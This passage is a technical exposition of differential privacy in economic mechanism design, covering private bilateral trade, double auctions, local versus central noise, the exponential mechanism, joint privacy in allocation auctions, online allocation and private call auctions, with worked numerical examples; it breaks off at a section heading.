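In a trade between a seller and a buyer, a broker has to find out whether the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Suppose the broker wants honesty to be each trader's best strategy whatever the other does, wants neither to lose by taking part, and will not subsidise the trade. Hagerty and Rogerson showed in 1987 that the broker can then do no better than post a fixed price that both traders may accept or refuse. The price can't depend on these two traders' reports, so the broker must base it on other information, such as the valuations of earlier traders.

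In *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade*, Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the price without exposing those earlier traders. They use central privacy, so the broker sees the true valuations and picks a price at random, favouring prices that would have worked well in the past. They prove that no private method comes close to the best price for every possible distribution of values. Suppose that in half the pairs, the seller values the item at $0 and the buyer values it just above some unknown number. In the other half, the seller values it just below that number and the buyer values it at $100. Only a price in the narrow gap around that number lets every pair trade, and a broker whose price must not depend much on any one valuation can't reliably find that gap.

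The problem disappears if no narrow range of values is too common. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the broker then needs about 1/α² + 1/(εα) past pairs to come within α of the largest possible gains from trade, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. For α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 pairs for accuracy and another 1,000 for privacy. Privacy adds more to the number of pairs needed if the broker wants to maximise profit, because 1/ε then multiplies the whole requirement instead of adding a separate term.

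This method protects the people whose data set the price, but the current buyer and seller still disclose whether their values are above or below it. Adding local noise to their answers greatly reduces the gains from trade. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 and the price is $50. Without noise, a quarter of pairs trade and the average gain is $12.50 per pair, counting those that don't trade. If each answer is flipped with probability 1/4, a quarter of pairs still trade, but in one trade out of four the good goes to the person who values it less, and the average gain falls to $6.25.

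Getting traders to participate is an even bigger problem. A seller who values the good at $100 has a 1/8 chance of being made to sell it for $50, so she expects to lose $6.25. A buyer who values it at nothing expects to lose the same amount. To keep them from dropping out, the broker has to pay every trader $6.25, or $12.50 per pair, which is twice what the trade is worth.

### Double auctions with noisy bids

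A double auction has many buyers and many sellers, so the price can come from an average of their bids, where noise partly cancels. Azize and colleagues cite a 2025 design by Huang and colleagues that uses local privacy. *MastDP*, by Hu, Chen and colleagues, describes an earlier design for trading radio spectrum that combines noise with encryption. Each trader adds a little noise to their bid and encrypts it, and the auctioneer can decrypt only the sum of all the bids. The noise in one bid is too small to protect it alone, but the total noise is enough to hide any individual's contribution to the sum. The auctioneer divides the sum by the number of traders to get the price. Buyers who bid above that price and sellers who bid below it may trade.

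Hu and colleagues' privacy proof covers the sum, and so the price, but not the list of winners. The noise protects the exact bids, but anyone who learns that a buyer won also learns that her bid was above the price, which is the fact that matters most for the allocation.

Their proof of truthfulness also wrongly assumes that a winning buyer pays the same price whether or not she bids honestly. Her own bid is part of the average that sets the price. In a market with 20 traders and a price of $50, a buyer who values a channel at $90 can bid $60, still win, and lower the price by $1.50. The gain shrinks as the market grows, so the auction is at best approximately truthful.

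If the traders trust the auctioneer, the auctioneer can add the noise to the choice of price instead. In *Differentially Private Double Spectrum Auction with Approximate Social Welfare Maximization* (2018), the auctioneer sees every true bid and randomly draws one price for sellers and another for buyers, giving higher probability to prices that produce more surplus. Each draw uses part of the total ε.

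## Is it cheaper to add noise to the outcome than to each report?

If a trusted party counts the true reports and adds noise only to the result, the noise only has to hide one resident's effect on that result. In a vote among 10,000 people at ε = ln 3, this makes the count about 67 times as accurate as randomly flipping individual reports does. But the trusted party sees everyone's true report.

### How far one report can move a result

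As with noise on a dollar amount, the trusted party sets the scale of the Laplace noise to the result's global sensitivity divided by ε. The global sensitivity of a quantity f is the maximum of |f(r) − f(r′)| over all pairs of report lists r and r′ that differ in one resident's entry.

The number of favourable reports has a global sensitivity of 1, whether the town has ten residents or a million. The total of dollar values between $0 and $100 has a global sensitivity of $100. Small differences in what the town counts can change the sensitivity. In an election that Nissim and Xiao describe, candidate A wins if A's lead over B exceeds a random draw from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. A voter who switches sides changes the lead by 2, so this election is only 2ε-differentially private. Guaranteeing ε-differential privacy requires a scale of 2/ε.

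Noise sensitivity is how often the decision changes when random noise is applied to everybody's report, averaged over all lists of types. Global sensitivity is the most the decision can change, on any list, when one report changes. If building counts as 1 and not building as 0, every rule that doesn't ignore the reports has a global sensitivity of 1. Majority rule and the odd-or-even rule therefore have the same global sensitivity, even though the odd-or-even rule has a much higher noise sensitivity.

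One measure can also be low when the other is high. When ten residents build only if all are in favour, noise at δ = 1/4 changes 0.2% of decisions, but the global sensitivity is still 1, because the tenth resident decides the outcome whenever the other nine are in favour. A privacy guarantee has to protect her even in that rare case, whereas a designer can use an average to predict the loss of surplus.

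### One vote count, two places for the noise

Suppose 10,000 residents vote on the library and ε is ln 3. If each report is flipped with probability 1/4, the number of "high" reports has a standard deviation of 43. Correcting the count for the noise, as described earlier, doubles this error to about 87 votes. If Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ln 3 is added to the true count instead, the standard deviation is about 1.3 votes, and the noisy count is off by more than five votes only 0.4% of the time.

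In a city of a million, the error from flipped reports rises to 866 votes, while the error from Laplace noise stays at 1.3. Flipping is slightly more accurate only when there are one or two residents. To match the accuracy of the Laplace count, the town of 10,000 could flip only about one report in 6,000, which means an ε of 8.7.

The general formula for the error from flipped reports is

√n / (e^(ε/2) − e^(−ε/2)),

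which is close to √n/ε when ε is small. Laplace noise on the count has a standard deviation of √2/ε. The same gap appears with dollar values. At ε = ln 3, hiding a value between $0 and $100 takes noise with a standard deviation of $129. Adding it to each of 10,000 reports gives the total an error of $12,900, and adding it once to the total gives an error of $129.

How much this helps the final decision depends on the rule. The table assumes that types are independent, fair coin tosses.

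| Rule | Decisions changed by flipping each report (ε = ln 3) | Decisions changed by central noise (ε = ln 3) |
|---|---|---|
| One resident decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority of 10,001 | 33% | 0.7% |
| Odd or even (large town) | 50% | 25% |

A trusted party can make any yes-or-no rule private by flipping its final decision with probability δ, which changes 25% of decisions here. When one resident decides, nothing better is possible, because the decision reveals her type. The same limit applies to the odd-or-even rule, where any resident could reverse the decision by changing her report. Under majority rule, the party can instead add Laplace noise to the count, and the noise matters only if the count is within a few votes of a tie. When b = 0, this noise costs the whole town about 70 cents of surplus on average, compared with about $1,000 when each report is flipped at random.

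### Why local methods can't catch up

As explained earlier, with two types any other local method is a noisier version of the flip, so asking different questions would not help. In *Distributed Private Data Analysis*, Beimel, Nissim and Omri (2011) proved a more general limit that also covers several rounds of questions. For a fixed number of rounds and ε of at most 1, every local method has a constant chance of missing the true count by an amount proportional to √n/ε.

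The proof compares two towns that look almost the same to anyone who sees only noisy reports. Suppose nobody in the first town wants the library, while each of the 10,000 residents in the second wants it with probability 1%, so about 100 do. At δ = 1/4, the first town produces 2,500 "high" reports on average and the second 2,550. The standard deviation is about 43, so an observer will often confuse the two. If the observer gives the same estimate of the number of supporters for both towns, that estimate must be wrong by about 50 or more in one of them.

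Beimel and colleagues' argument works for any form of local noise. They set each resident's chance of wanting the library in proportion to 1/(ε√n), so the number of supporters is proportional to √n/ε. Privacy makes each message nearly as likely in one town as in the other. The combined evidence from all n messages then stays below a fixed limit, however large n is.

Their limit weakens as the number of rounds grows. Cheu, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling*, credit the √n/ε bound both to them and to Chan, Shi and Song (2012), in *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation*. Later work found that extra rounds essentially do not improve accuracy if the server sees every message. Cheu and colleagues also observed that only very large companies such as Apple and Google, with billions of users, had adopted local privacy.

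### Doing without a trusted counter

Cheu (2022) calls the trusted party a single point of failure. Several methods achieve most of the accuracy without a trusted party, but each relies on some other form of trust.

One way is to add a little noise to each report and encrypt it, as in the previous section's spectrum auction. In Beimel and colleagues' version, the residents can decrypt the total only by acting together. Even if half the residents pool what they know, enough noise remains to protect the others, and the error grows only with the logarithm of n.

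This protection assumes that nobody has enough computing power to break the encryption. Without that assumption, a protocol of fixed form needs more than 12.5 million messages to get well below the local error in a few rounds while protecting against any 5,000 of 10,000 residents colluding. With encryption, the number of messages is only proportional to the population.

Another approach is to shuffle the reports. In Cheu and colleagues' simplest protocol, each resident sends her true answer with probability 1 − p and the result of a coin toss with probability p. A shuffler puts the answers in random order before the town sees them, so the town learns only how many said "yes". Some residents' random answers help hide everyone else's, so each report needs much less noise. The total number of random answers needed is proportional to ln(1/η)/ε², however many people live in the town.

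The slack η appears because the protocol satisfies approximate differential privacy, a weaker condition that adds a small allowance to the usual bound:

Pr[M(r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(r′) ∈ S] + η.

The error in the count is proportional to √(ln(1/η))/ε and does not grow with n. According to *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026), adding noise proportional to 1/(nε) per user now gives shuffled counts an error of order 1/ε, the same as central noise.

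Residents have to trust the shuffler, because almost all the reports it handles are true. They can rely on it less if a chain of servers does the shuffling. Residents encrypt each message in layers, and each server removes one layer and reorders the batch, so one honest server is enough to hide who sent what. *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019) warns that the guarantee weakens as more users deviate from the protocol, so residents also depend on one another. The survey respondents who refused to give a false answer when the coin required it would weaken their neighbours' privacy here too.

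A more recent method keeps the noise on each report but makes it correlated. In a simple version, two neighbours secretly agree on a large random number. One adds it to her report and the other subtracts it, so each report is unreadable on its own but the numbers cancel in the total. Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* that a more elaborate construction can bring the error in a sum as close as desired to the best possible with central noise. The privacy guarantee holds even if the server knows everyone else's data and noise. The result doesn't contradict the lower bound, because residents must set up the correlations without the server seeing them. The paper leaves open how to do so efficiently and securely.

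These methods don't fit the earlier scheme for funding the library, in which the town billed each resident according to the report it received from her. Shuffling removes the names, encryption reveals only the total, and correlated noise can make an individual report almost meaningless. The methods suit a town that wants a vote without payments or plans to charge everyone the same amount.

### Choosing among many outcomes

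Adding noise to a count works for a yes-or-no decision, but a town may have to choose among hundreds of plans. In 2007, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced the exponential mechanism for such choices. It uses central privacy, so a trusted party sees how much each resident values every outcome. Suppose those values lie between 0 and 1 unit.

1. For each outcome s, the party adds up everyone's reported values to get the total W(s).
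2. It gives that outcome a weight of e^(εW(s)/2).
3. It draws one outcome at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

If three plans have total values of 100, 98 and 90 and ε is 1, the party chooses them with probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. On average, the chosen plan is worth about 0.6 units less than the best one. A larger ε makes the best plan more likely to be chosen, and at ε = 0 all plans are equally likely.

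The exponent contains ε/2 instead of ε because a resident's report affects the probabilities in two ways. It can change any outcome's total by at most 1, so it changes that outcome's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). It can also change the sum of the weights, by which the party divides, by up to the same factor. Together, they change an outcome's probability by a factor of at most e^ε.

### How much surplus the random choice costs

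Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, found that the mechanism maximizes a quantity they call free social welfare. For any way of choosing the outcome at random, this is

expected surplus + (2/ε) × entropy.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. It equals −∑ q(s) ln q(s), where q(s) is the probability of outcome s. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and largest, at ln N, when all N outcomes are equally likely. The name comes from physics, where the particles of a gas spread over their possible states in the way that minimizes free energy. The temperature of the gas corresponds to 1/ε.

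To see why the exponential mechanism does best, let Z be the sum of all the weights and p(s) = e^(εW(s)/2)/Z the mechanism's probability of choosing s. Then W(s) = (2/ε)(ln p(s) + ln Z). Substituting this into the definition gives the free social welfare of any other set of probabilities q:

(2/ε) ln Z − (2/ε) ∑ q(s) ln(q(s)/p(s)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. Free social welfare is therefore highest when q = p.

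A limit on the lost surplus follows in two steps. Always choosing the best outcome has zero entropy, so its free social welfare is just the maximum surplus. The exponential mechanism's free social welfare is at least as high, and its entropy is at most ln N. Therefore

maximum surplus ≤ expected surplus + (2/ε) ln N,

and the expected loss is at most (2/ε) ln N.

Huang and Kannan also bound the chance of an unusually bad draw, but their Theorem 1 is missing a factor of 2. It gives a probability of at most e^(−t) that the loss exceeds (ln N + t)/ε. The correct threshold is 2(ln N + t)/ε, which is equivalent to the bound in Nissim and Xiao's survey, as the hospital example below confirms.

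### Three hospitals from twenty sites

Huang and Kannan apply the mechanism to a government deciding where to build new hospitals. A resident's value for each set of sites may depend on her health and how far she lives from the nearest site. Reports of these values are sensitive because people who value a nearby hospital highly are more likely to be ill.

Suppose the government can build on 3 of 20 sites. There are 1,140 possible sets of sites, and ln 1,140 is about 7.04, so at ε = 1 the expected loss is at most about 14 units, regardless of population. If the best set is worth 5,000 units to a town of 10,000, the expected loss is at most 0.3% of the surplus. If each unit is worth $100, that is $1,400 for the town, or 14 cents per resident. In a village of 100 where the best set is worth 50 units, the same bound is 28% of the surplus.

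The number of sites affects the bound much less than ε does. Doubling the sites from 20 to 40 gives nearly nine times as many sets but raises the bound only from 14 to 18 units. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 raises it from 14 to 141. The loss stays manageable here because everyone shares the same few hospitals. Dividing many separate items among many people creates far more possible outcomes, and Huang and Kannan prove that losses are then much harder to avoid.

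The true worst case is an average loss of 9.1 units, below the 14 units above. It occurs when one set of sites is worth about 11.1 units more than each of the other 1,139. The mechanism then picks the best set only 18% of the time. This case also shows that the printed theorem is missing a factor of 2. With t = 3, the chance of losing more than 10 units should be at most 5% under that theorem, but here it is 82%. The corrected threshold is 20 units.

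Local noise would be far less accurate. Suppose each of 10,000 residents has one favourite set and reports it through randomised response with 1,140 possible answers at ε = 1. Each resident's true answer is reported only 0.24% of the time, and the corrected count for a set that nobody wants has a standard deviation of nearly 2,000 votes. Other local methods do better, but they still need many more people as the number of options grows.

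Cheu and colleagues compare how many people are needed under each form of privacy for a related problem, where each person approves or disapproves of each of d options and the designer wants one whose approval is within 10 percentage points of the highest. At ε = 1, the number needed is proportional to ln d with central privacy, but at least proportional to d ln d with local privacy. Shuffling helps less here than it does with a single count. If each person sends only one message, shuffling still requires exponentially more people than central privacy.

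The exponential mechanism can be slow when there are many outcomes. Comparing 1,140 sets is easy, but choosing 10 sites from 100 gives about 17 trillion sets. Huang and Kannan note that finding the best set is computationally hard in general, even without privacy. A trusted party also has to collect much more information than in a vote, since a resident may value every set differently.

### Payments that make honesty optimal

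The loss calculation assumes truthful reports. Differential privacy alone keeps the possible gain from lying small, and Huang and Kannan add payments that eliminate it.

Let Z₋ᵢ be the sum of the weights when the party leaves out resident i's report. The resident pays

(2/ε) ln Z₋ᵢ − (the others' expected surplus + (2/ε) × entropy).

The first term is the highest free social welfare the others could have without her. The expression in brackets is what they have when she takes part, so she pays for any reduction she causes. As ε grows, this becomes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a general form of the second-price auction in which each person pays the amount by which her presence reduces others' surplus.

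If we subtract the payment from the resident's own expected value, her expected gain is

(free social welfare with her true values included) − (2/ε) ln Z₋ᵢ.

She cannot affect the last term. The mechanism maximizes free social welfare for the values it receives, so she does best by reporting her true values, whatever the others report. Her gain is then (2/ε) ln(Z/Z₋ᵢ), which is never negative because adding her values can only increase the weights. The mechanism is therefore incentive compatible and satisfies the participation constraint for people who care only about their average gain.

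For example, suppose ε is 1 and the other residents' values add up to 100 units for site A and 98 for site B. One more resident values B at 1 unit ($100) and A at nothing. Her report raises the chance of B from 26.9% to 37.8%, which is worth $10.86 to her. She pays $5.59 under the formula. Her average gain after the payment is $32.16, compared with $26.89 if she had reported no preference and paid nothing.

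### Bills that people cannot refuse

This resident is better off on average, but she may still regret taking part. If the town charges her $5.59 regardless of the outcome, she pays it even when the hospital goes to site A. The town might want to guarantee that nobody pays more than the outcome is worth to them, a requirement called ex-post individual rationality. Huang and Kannan point out that no private mechanism with a non-trivial payment rule can satisfy it.

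Suppose a resident values every outcome at zero. Under the promise, her chance of having to pay must be zero. Under differential privacy, a different report can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, so it stays zero. The town could therefore never charge anybody, however much they valued the hospital.

This argument assumes that the observer can see her bill. If only the resident and the town see it, her bill can depend on her report without revealing the report to anyone else. The town could charge the resident in the example $14.81 if it builds at B and nothing if it builds at A. Her average payment would still be $5.59, and she would never pay more than the result is worth to her.

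Even a private bill can reveal something about other people, because the payment formula uses everybody's reports. Huang and Kannan therefore add Laplace noise to the bills. All payments before noise lie between 0 and 1 unit, so one resident's report can change another's payment by at most 1. If each person sees only their own bill, noise of scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of $141, so a resident who owes $5.59 may well be billed $100 or be paid $100 instead. The noise averages zero, so honesty and participation remain worthwhile on average, but the guarantee that nobody pays too much is lost again.

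If the town publishes all the bills, the scale of the noise rises to n/ε, because a single report might affect every bill. With 10,000 residents and ε = 1, the noise on each bill has a standard deviation of about $1.4 million. (The figures that Huang and Kannan call total variance are the square roots of the true variances.) Huang and Kannan note that a method designed for a particular problem might need less noise.

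The bills also weaken privacy. If the choice of sites and each private bill have a privacy parameter of ε = 1, the guarantee against someone who sees the choice and one bill is only ε = 2. If ten residents compare their bills, the guarantee for everyone else weakens to ε = 11.

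## Can scarce goods be divided privately among many people?

Because everyone in a town uses the same hospital, choosing its site slightly at random can hide what any one resident wanted. Appointments and school places are harder to allocate privately because each goes to one person, and the allocation is efficient only if it follows what each person wants. Anyone who sees who got what can then infer much of what people asked for. Ordinary differential privacy rules out this inference, so it also rules out efficient allocation. Joint differential privacy, a weaker guarantee, permits nearly efficient allocations if there are enough copies of each good and people see only what they receive.

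### Why an efficient allocation gives people away

Suppose a town offers every resident free counselling, either for debt or for drinking, and has room for everybody in both. Each resident needs one kind and has no use for the other, so the town could grant every request. Under ε-differential privacy, however, a resident's request can change the probability that she is assigned to debt counselling by a factor of at most e^ε. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) shows that any such mechanism will, for some requests, give the wrong good to at least 1/(1 + e^ε) of people on average, however large the supply.

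That share equals the flip probability δ. A trusted party who sees every true request can therefore do no better than residents who flip their own requests at random. At ε = ln 3, a quarter of residents get the wrong counselling either way. But in the vote among 10,000 residents, the trusted party's count was 67 times as accurate.

The problem grows with the number of different goods. Huang and Kannan consider n oil companies and n oil fields, where each company gets one field and values it at at most one unit. They prove that if a private mechanism loses at most n/10 units of surplus, its ε must grow like log n.

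For the proof, let each company want a single field, picked at random, and value it at one unit.

1. Some fields attract several companies and about 37% attract none, so the best allocation is worth about 0.63n on average.
2. A mechanism that loses at most n/10 still achieves more than n/2. On average, a company therefore gets the field it wants with a probability of at least 1/2.
3. At most 1/2 remains for the other n − 1 fields, so a company gets any particular unwanted field with an average probability of at most 1/(2(n − 1)).
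4. For at least one company and field, wanting the field must therefore make the company at least n − 1 times as likely to get it. Privacy limits this factor to e^ε, so e^ε ≥ n − 1.

With 1,000 companies, ε must be at least 6.9. The exponential mechanism needs an ε that grows at the same rate as this minimum, but with a much larger constant. There are n! ways to assign the fields, so the bound on its expected loss is (2/ε) ln n!. For 1,000 companies, this bound falls to 100 units only when ε reaches about 118, and even an ε of 6.9 gives them little protection.

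Spreading the decisions over time doesn't remove the obstacle. Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues (2026), in *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy*, study an allocator who serves T people one after another from a limited budget. If only one of ten treatments works for each person, an allocator bound by ordinary privacy at ε = ln 3 picks the right one at most 25% of the time. With 100 treatments, the limit is 3%. When the budget would cover most people, the total loss therefore grows in proportion to T. Allowing the slack η barely helps, because the allocator can then guarantee at most a share η of the best possible result in the long run.

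### Hiding each person's share from the others

These arguments assume an observer who sees everyone's allocation. But a resident's neighbours don't need to know which counselling she receives. Joint differential privacy, which Hsu and colleagues credit to Kearns and others, assumes an observer who sees every allocation except hers.

Let M₋ᵢ(r) be everything that people other than i receive when the list of reports is r. The mechanism M is (ε, η)-jointly differentially private if, for every person i, every two lists r and r′ that differ only in i's report, and every set S of possible allocations to the others,

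Pr[M₋ᵢ(r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ᵢ(r′) ∈ S] + η.

The guarantee holds even if everyone else pools what they know and what they received. In the counselling example, the town can now grant every request with ε = 0, because no resident's request affects what anyone else gets.

Joint privacy does not protect residents from the town, which collects their true reports. It also does not protect a resident from someone who sees her allocation, such as a neighbour who meets her in the waiting room. It would do little for the oil companies, since rivals can see who drills where. If one resident's allocation becomes public, she loses her protection but the others keep theirs, because each resident's guarantee already assumes that an observer knows what everyone else received.

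### An auction with public prices and hidden bids

When supply is limited, one person's request can displace another's, and the displaced person may learn something from it. Hsu and colleagues limit this leak by coordinating people through prices. They start from an ascending auction that Kelso and Crawford described in 1982.

Two residents, Ann and Beth, each want one appointment, and the town has one in the morning and one in the evening. Ann values the morning at $90 and the evening at $60. Beth values them at $80 and $20. Both prices start at zero, and each bid raises the price of that appointment by $10. Whoever has no appointment bids on the one with the larger gain, meaning its value to her minus its price. Ann and Beth outbid each other for the morning until its price reaches $40. Ann would then gain $50 from the morning and $60 from the evening, so she switches to the evening. Beth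 keeps the morning, and the surplus is $80 + $60 = $140, compared with $90 + $20 = $110 if they swapped.

Each good has s copies, which are held by its s most recent bidders, and its price rises after every s bids. When nobody wants to bid any more, everyone has her favourite good at the final prices, and a standard theorem of economics implies that the allocation is efficient. In the version by Hsu and colleagues, the algorithm simulates all the bidding from the residents' reports. Nobody pays the prices, which only steer people towards different goods.

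The prices depend only on how many bids each good has received, so the private version replaces those counts with noisy ones.

1. A counter for each good publishes a noisy running total of its bids. Fresh noise on every total would use up too much privacy, so the counter adds noise to blocks of bids whose lengths are powers of two. The total after 13 bids, for instance, combines a block of eight, a block of four and a single bid. Each bid enters only a few blocks, and each total needs only a few.
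2. The noisy totals determine the prices. Each resident's simulated bids follow from these prices and her own values.
3. The auction stops once only a small share of residents still want to bid. This leaves a few people without a good they want, but it caps the number of bids per person regardless of how many goods or people there are. The cap limits how much noise the counters need.
4. The town holds back some copies of each good, because a counter that runs behind may lead too many residents to conclude that they have won.

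The published price history is differentially private in the ordinary sense. Each resident can use it and her own values to work out which good she won. Hsu and colleagues compare the history to a billboard and prove that any mechanism of this form is jointly private. A change in one resident's report doesn't change the others' values, so it can affect their allocations only through the billboard.

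### How many copies are enough

Let the largest possible value of a good be one unit, and let α be the surplus the town is willing to lose per resident. Hsu and colleagues prove that their auction loses at most αn with high probability if the number of copies of each good is at least proportional to

1/(α³ε),

multiplied by powers of the logarithms of the number of people, the number of types of good and 1/α. The required supply grows slowly with the population. At α = 0.1, a population 10,000 times as large needs less than three times as many copies. Halving ε doubles the requirement, and halving α multiplies it by more than eight.

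The constants are enormous, however. For a town of 10,000 with ten types of good, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof's formula requires about 60 billion copies of each good, yet 10,000 copies of each would be enough to give everyone their first choice without an auction. The constants are probably loose, and the auction may do better than its proof guarantees, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a town of this size. It does show that the necessary supply becomes a tiny fraction of the population as the population grows.

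With one copy of each good, even joint privacy is too strict. Suppose again that there is one morning and one evening appointment. Carla values one of them at $100 and the other at nothing. Dora asks for one of the two at random and values it at $25. In the efficient allocation, Dora gets her choice exactly when Carla wanted the other appointment, so Dora can infer Carla's request from her own result. Joint privacy limits how much Dora's chances can depend on that request. At any ε up to ln 3, the best the town can do is never give Dora her choice. This costs an average of $12.50 out of the $112.50 that the efficient allocation yields on average. A town made up of many such pairs loses the same 11%, so its total loss grows in proportion to the population.

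Hsu and colleagues' general proof uses several low-value "spy" bidders to detect each real bidder's choice. It shows that, for ε below 0.1 and s copies of each good, the loss per person must sometimes exceed about 1/(16s(s + 1)) units. A town that wants to lose no more than 0.01 units per person therefore needs at least three copies of each good. The auction's formula calls for trillions at that accuracy, and these results don't establish how many copies between those two figures are necessary.

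### Goods that people want together

The auction works when people want at most one good, or several goods that are substitutes. It can fail when goods are worth more together, such as a flight and a hotel room for the same night, because prices that balance supply and demand may not exist. The published version also accepts weaker protection against strategic reports to improve accuracy.

*Jointly Private Convex Programming* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2014) removes both restrictions, but its solutions may initially be fractional. Its running example is an electricity company that can switch off customers' air conditioners for short periods on a hot day. The company wants to give every customer some cooling during each hour they are home, without exceeding its generating capacity. To do this, it needs to know when customers are home, which they may not want others to learn.

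Some constraints concern only one customer, such as the hours when she needs cooling, while others are shared, such as total capacity in each ten-minute slot. The algorithm sets a price for each shared constraint and finds every customer's best schedule at those prices. It then adds noise to the difference between total demand and capacity, adjusts the prices, and repeats. Each customer receives the average of her schedules over all rounds. As in the auction, the prices are a billboard, and other people's data affect a customer's schedule only through the prices.

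Apart from logarithmic factors, the total error is proportional to the number of shared constraints divided by ε, and hardly depends on the number of customers. If the number of customers and the capacity both increase tenfold, the error as a share of the surplus falls by nearly 90%. The basic solution may exceed capacity slightly, but the company can prevent this by planning for slightly less capacity than it has.

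In this version, customers can also pay the prices. Each then gets her favourite schedule at those prices, which her own report can barely change, so she has little to gain by lying.

### When people arrive one at a time

Both methods collect all the reports before deciding anything. In the online problem, the allocator has to serve each person before the next one arrives, and a shared budget links the decisions. Yang and colleagues describe how this leaks information when the budget is a computer's battery. An attacker sends the computer requests of his own. If it serves them worse than usual, he can infer that someone has just used a lot of energy. If he also knows when a particular person tends to use the system, he can infer how heavy that person's tasks are.

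An example with a budget that covers only one of two people shows how much efficiency is lost by preventing this. The first person values the item at either $10,000 or $0, and the second values it at $100. The efficient choice is to serve the first if she values the item and the second otherwise. Let q be the probability that the second is refused when the first has the high value. The allocator then achieves at most about a share q of the best possible result, since serving the first means refusing the second. Joint privacy requires that the second still be refused with probability at least q/e^ε when the first values the item at $0, so the allocator then achieves at most a share 1 − q/e^ε. The worse of the two shares is highest when they are equal, at q = e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

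Yang and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no jointly private allocator can guarantee a share of the best possible result, known as the competitive ratio, above

1 − (1 − η)/(e^ε + 1).

With η = 0, this ceiling equals 1 − δ, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 75% at ε = ln 3. In the two-person example, the allocator reaches it by randomly flipping the first person's report.

The ceiling measures how much efficiency is lost to privacy when the allocator knows what the second person will want. An allocator who doesn't know this may be unable to guarantee much more than half of the best result even when nobody cares about privacy, as in the earlier market stall example. The privacy ceiling never falls below 50%, so not knowing future demand can limit the result more than privacy does.

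Yang and colleagues' algorithms set a price on the shared resource and give each person the option worth the most after subtracting the cost of the resources it uses. To protect privacy, the allocator tracks the remaining budget with a noisy estimate and keeps some in reserve in case the estimate is too high. One version adds noise to each person's resource use. It also works without a trusted party, because people can choose their own allocation and share only the noisy figure. The other version requires a trusted allocator, who adds noise to blocks of past use, as the auction's counters do with bids.

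If people's needs are independent draws from one distribution, the total loss in both versions grows roughly with √T, so the average loss per person approaches zero as T grows. Cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound on the loss by about ten when noise is added to each person's use, but only by about three with a trusted allocator. For arbitrary sequences of people, both versions approach the best guarantee possible without privacy. With a single resource, that guarantee is the average budget per person divided by the most one person can use.

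In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues had a system with a 10 kWh battery assign each of 4,000 requests to one of 11 language models, whose energy use varied. They repeated this for 440 sequences of requests. Without privacy, the best method achieved 92% of the highest possible total reward on average, and a greedy method that always picked the best model the remaining charge could run achieved 71%. The table shows the averages for the private methods at η = 0.001.

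| ε | Trusted allocator | Noise on each person's use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 78% |
| 4 | 82% | 62% |
| 2 | 74% | 44% |
| 1 | 57% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

In a separate comparison at ε = 10 and η = 0.01, a method that satisfied ordinary differential privacy achieved 59%, while the trusted allocator under joint privacy achieved 88%. On the worst single sequence, they achieved 51% and 83% respectively. A second experiment, on bidding for online advertisements, produced a similar ranking.

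The private methods do best when their privacy guarantees are weak. At ε = 10, one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. At η = 0.01, a system could expose each person with 1% probability and still comply, or about 40 people in a sequence of 4,000. At ε = 1, where the guarantee starts to be meaningful, both private methods do worse than the greedy one.

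Much of this loss comes from the reserve. Yang and colleagues' formula eventually requires the trusted allocator to hold back more than half of the battery at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, the required reserve exceeds the whole battery from the second request on, so the system stops serving people almost immediately. The reserve grows far more slowly than the number of requests, so a system with a much larger battery and many more users could provide stronger privacy without reserving too much of the battery.

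### A stock exchange

Traders have commercial reasons to hide their orders, since others can profit from knowing that a large one is coming. In a call auction, an exchange collects orders and then executes them together at one price. The New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ use call auctions to set opening and closing prices. *Differentially Private Call Auctions and Market Impact* (Diana, Elzayn and colleagues, 2020) presents a jointly private version.

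In the private version, the exchange uses the exponential mechanism to choose a price at which many shares can change hands. Each trader has a lottery number that does not depend on her order, and the exchange privately chooses one cut-off for buyers and another for sellers. A trader who accepts the price trades if her number is within the cut-off for her side. The price and the two cut-offs are the billboard.

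An exchange that keeps each trade private can't always have equal numbers of buyers and sellers. If it did, all the traders but one could compare their trades, count one more purchase than sales, and conclude that the remaining trader had sold. The exchange therefore has to buy or sell the difference itself.

With 10,000 traders who each trade one share, 1,000 possible prices and a total ε of 1, the bounds of Diana and colleagues imply that the auction loses at most 235 trades with at least 97% probability. The exchange buys or sells at most 332 shares on its own account with at least 98% probability. Both limits grow only logarithmically with the number of traders and are inversely proportional to ε. Any private way of choosing the price has a worst-case loss of at least order 1/ε.

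The privacy guarantee is weaker for larger orders, because a fund that trades 100 shares counts as 100 traders. To give that fund an ε of 1, the exchange would have to set ε at 0.01 per share. The limit on lost trades would then rise to about 23,500. That is more than a market of 10,000 shares could execute, but a small fraction of the volume in a heavily traded stock.

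## Does privacy noise make people more honest or less?

People lie to a mechanism to change its outcome, and noise that hides a report also limits how much the report can affect that outcome. McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that privacy therefore gives people less reason to lie. But it also gives them less reason to tell the truth, so if they dislike being exposed, even a small risk of exposure may make them lie.

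### Why lies gain little

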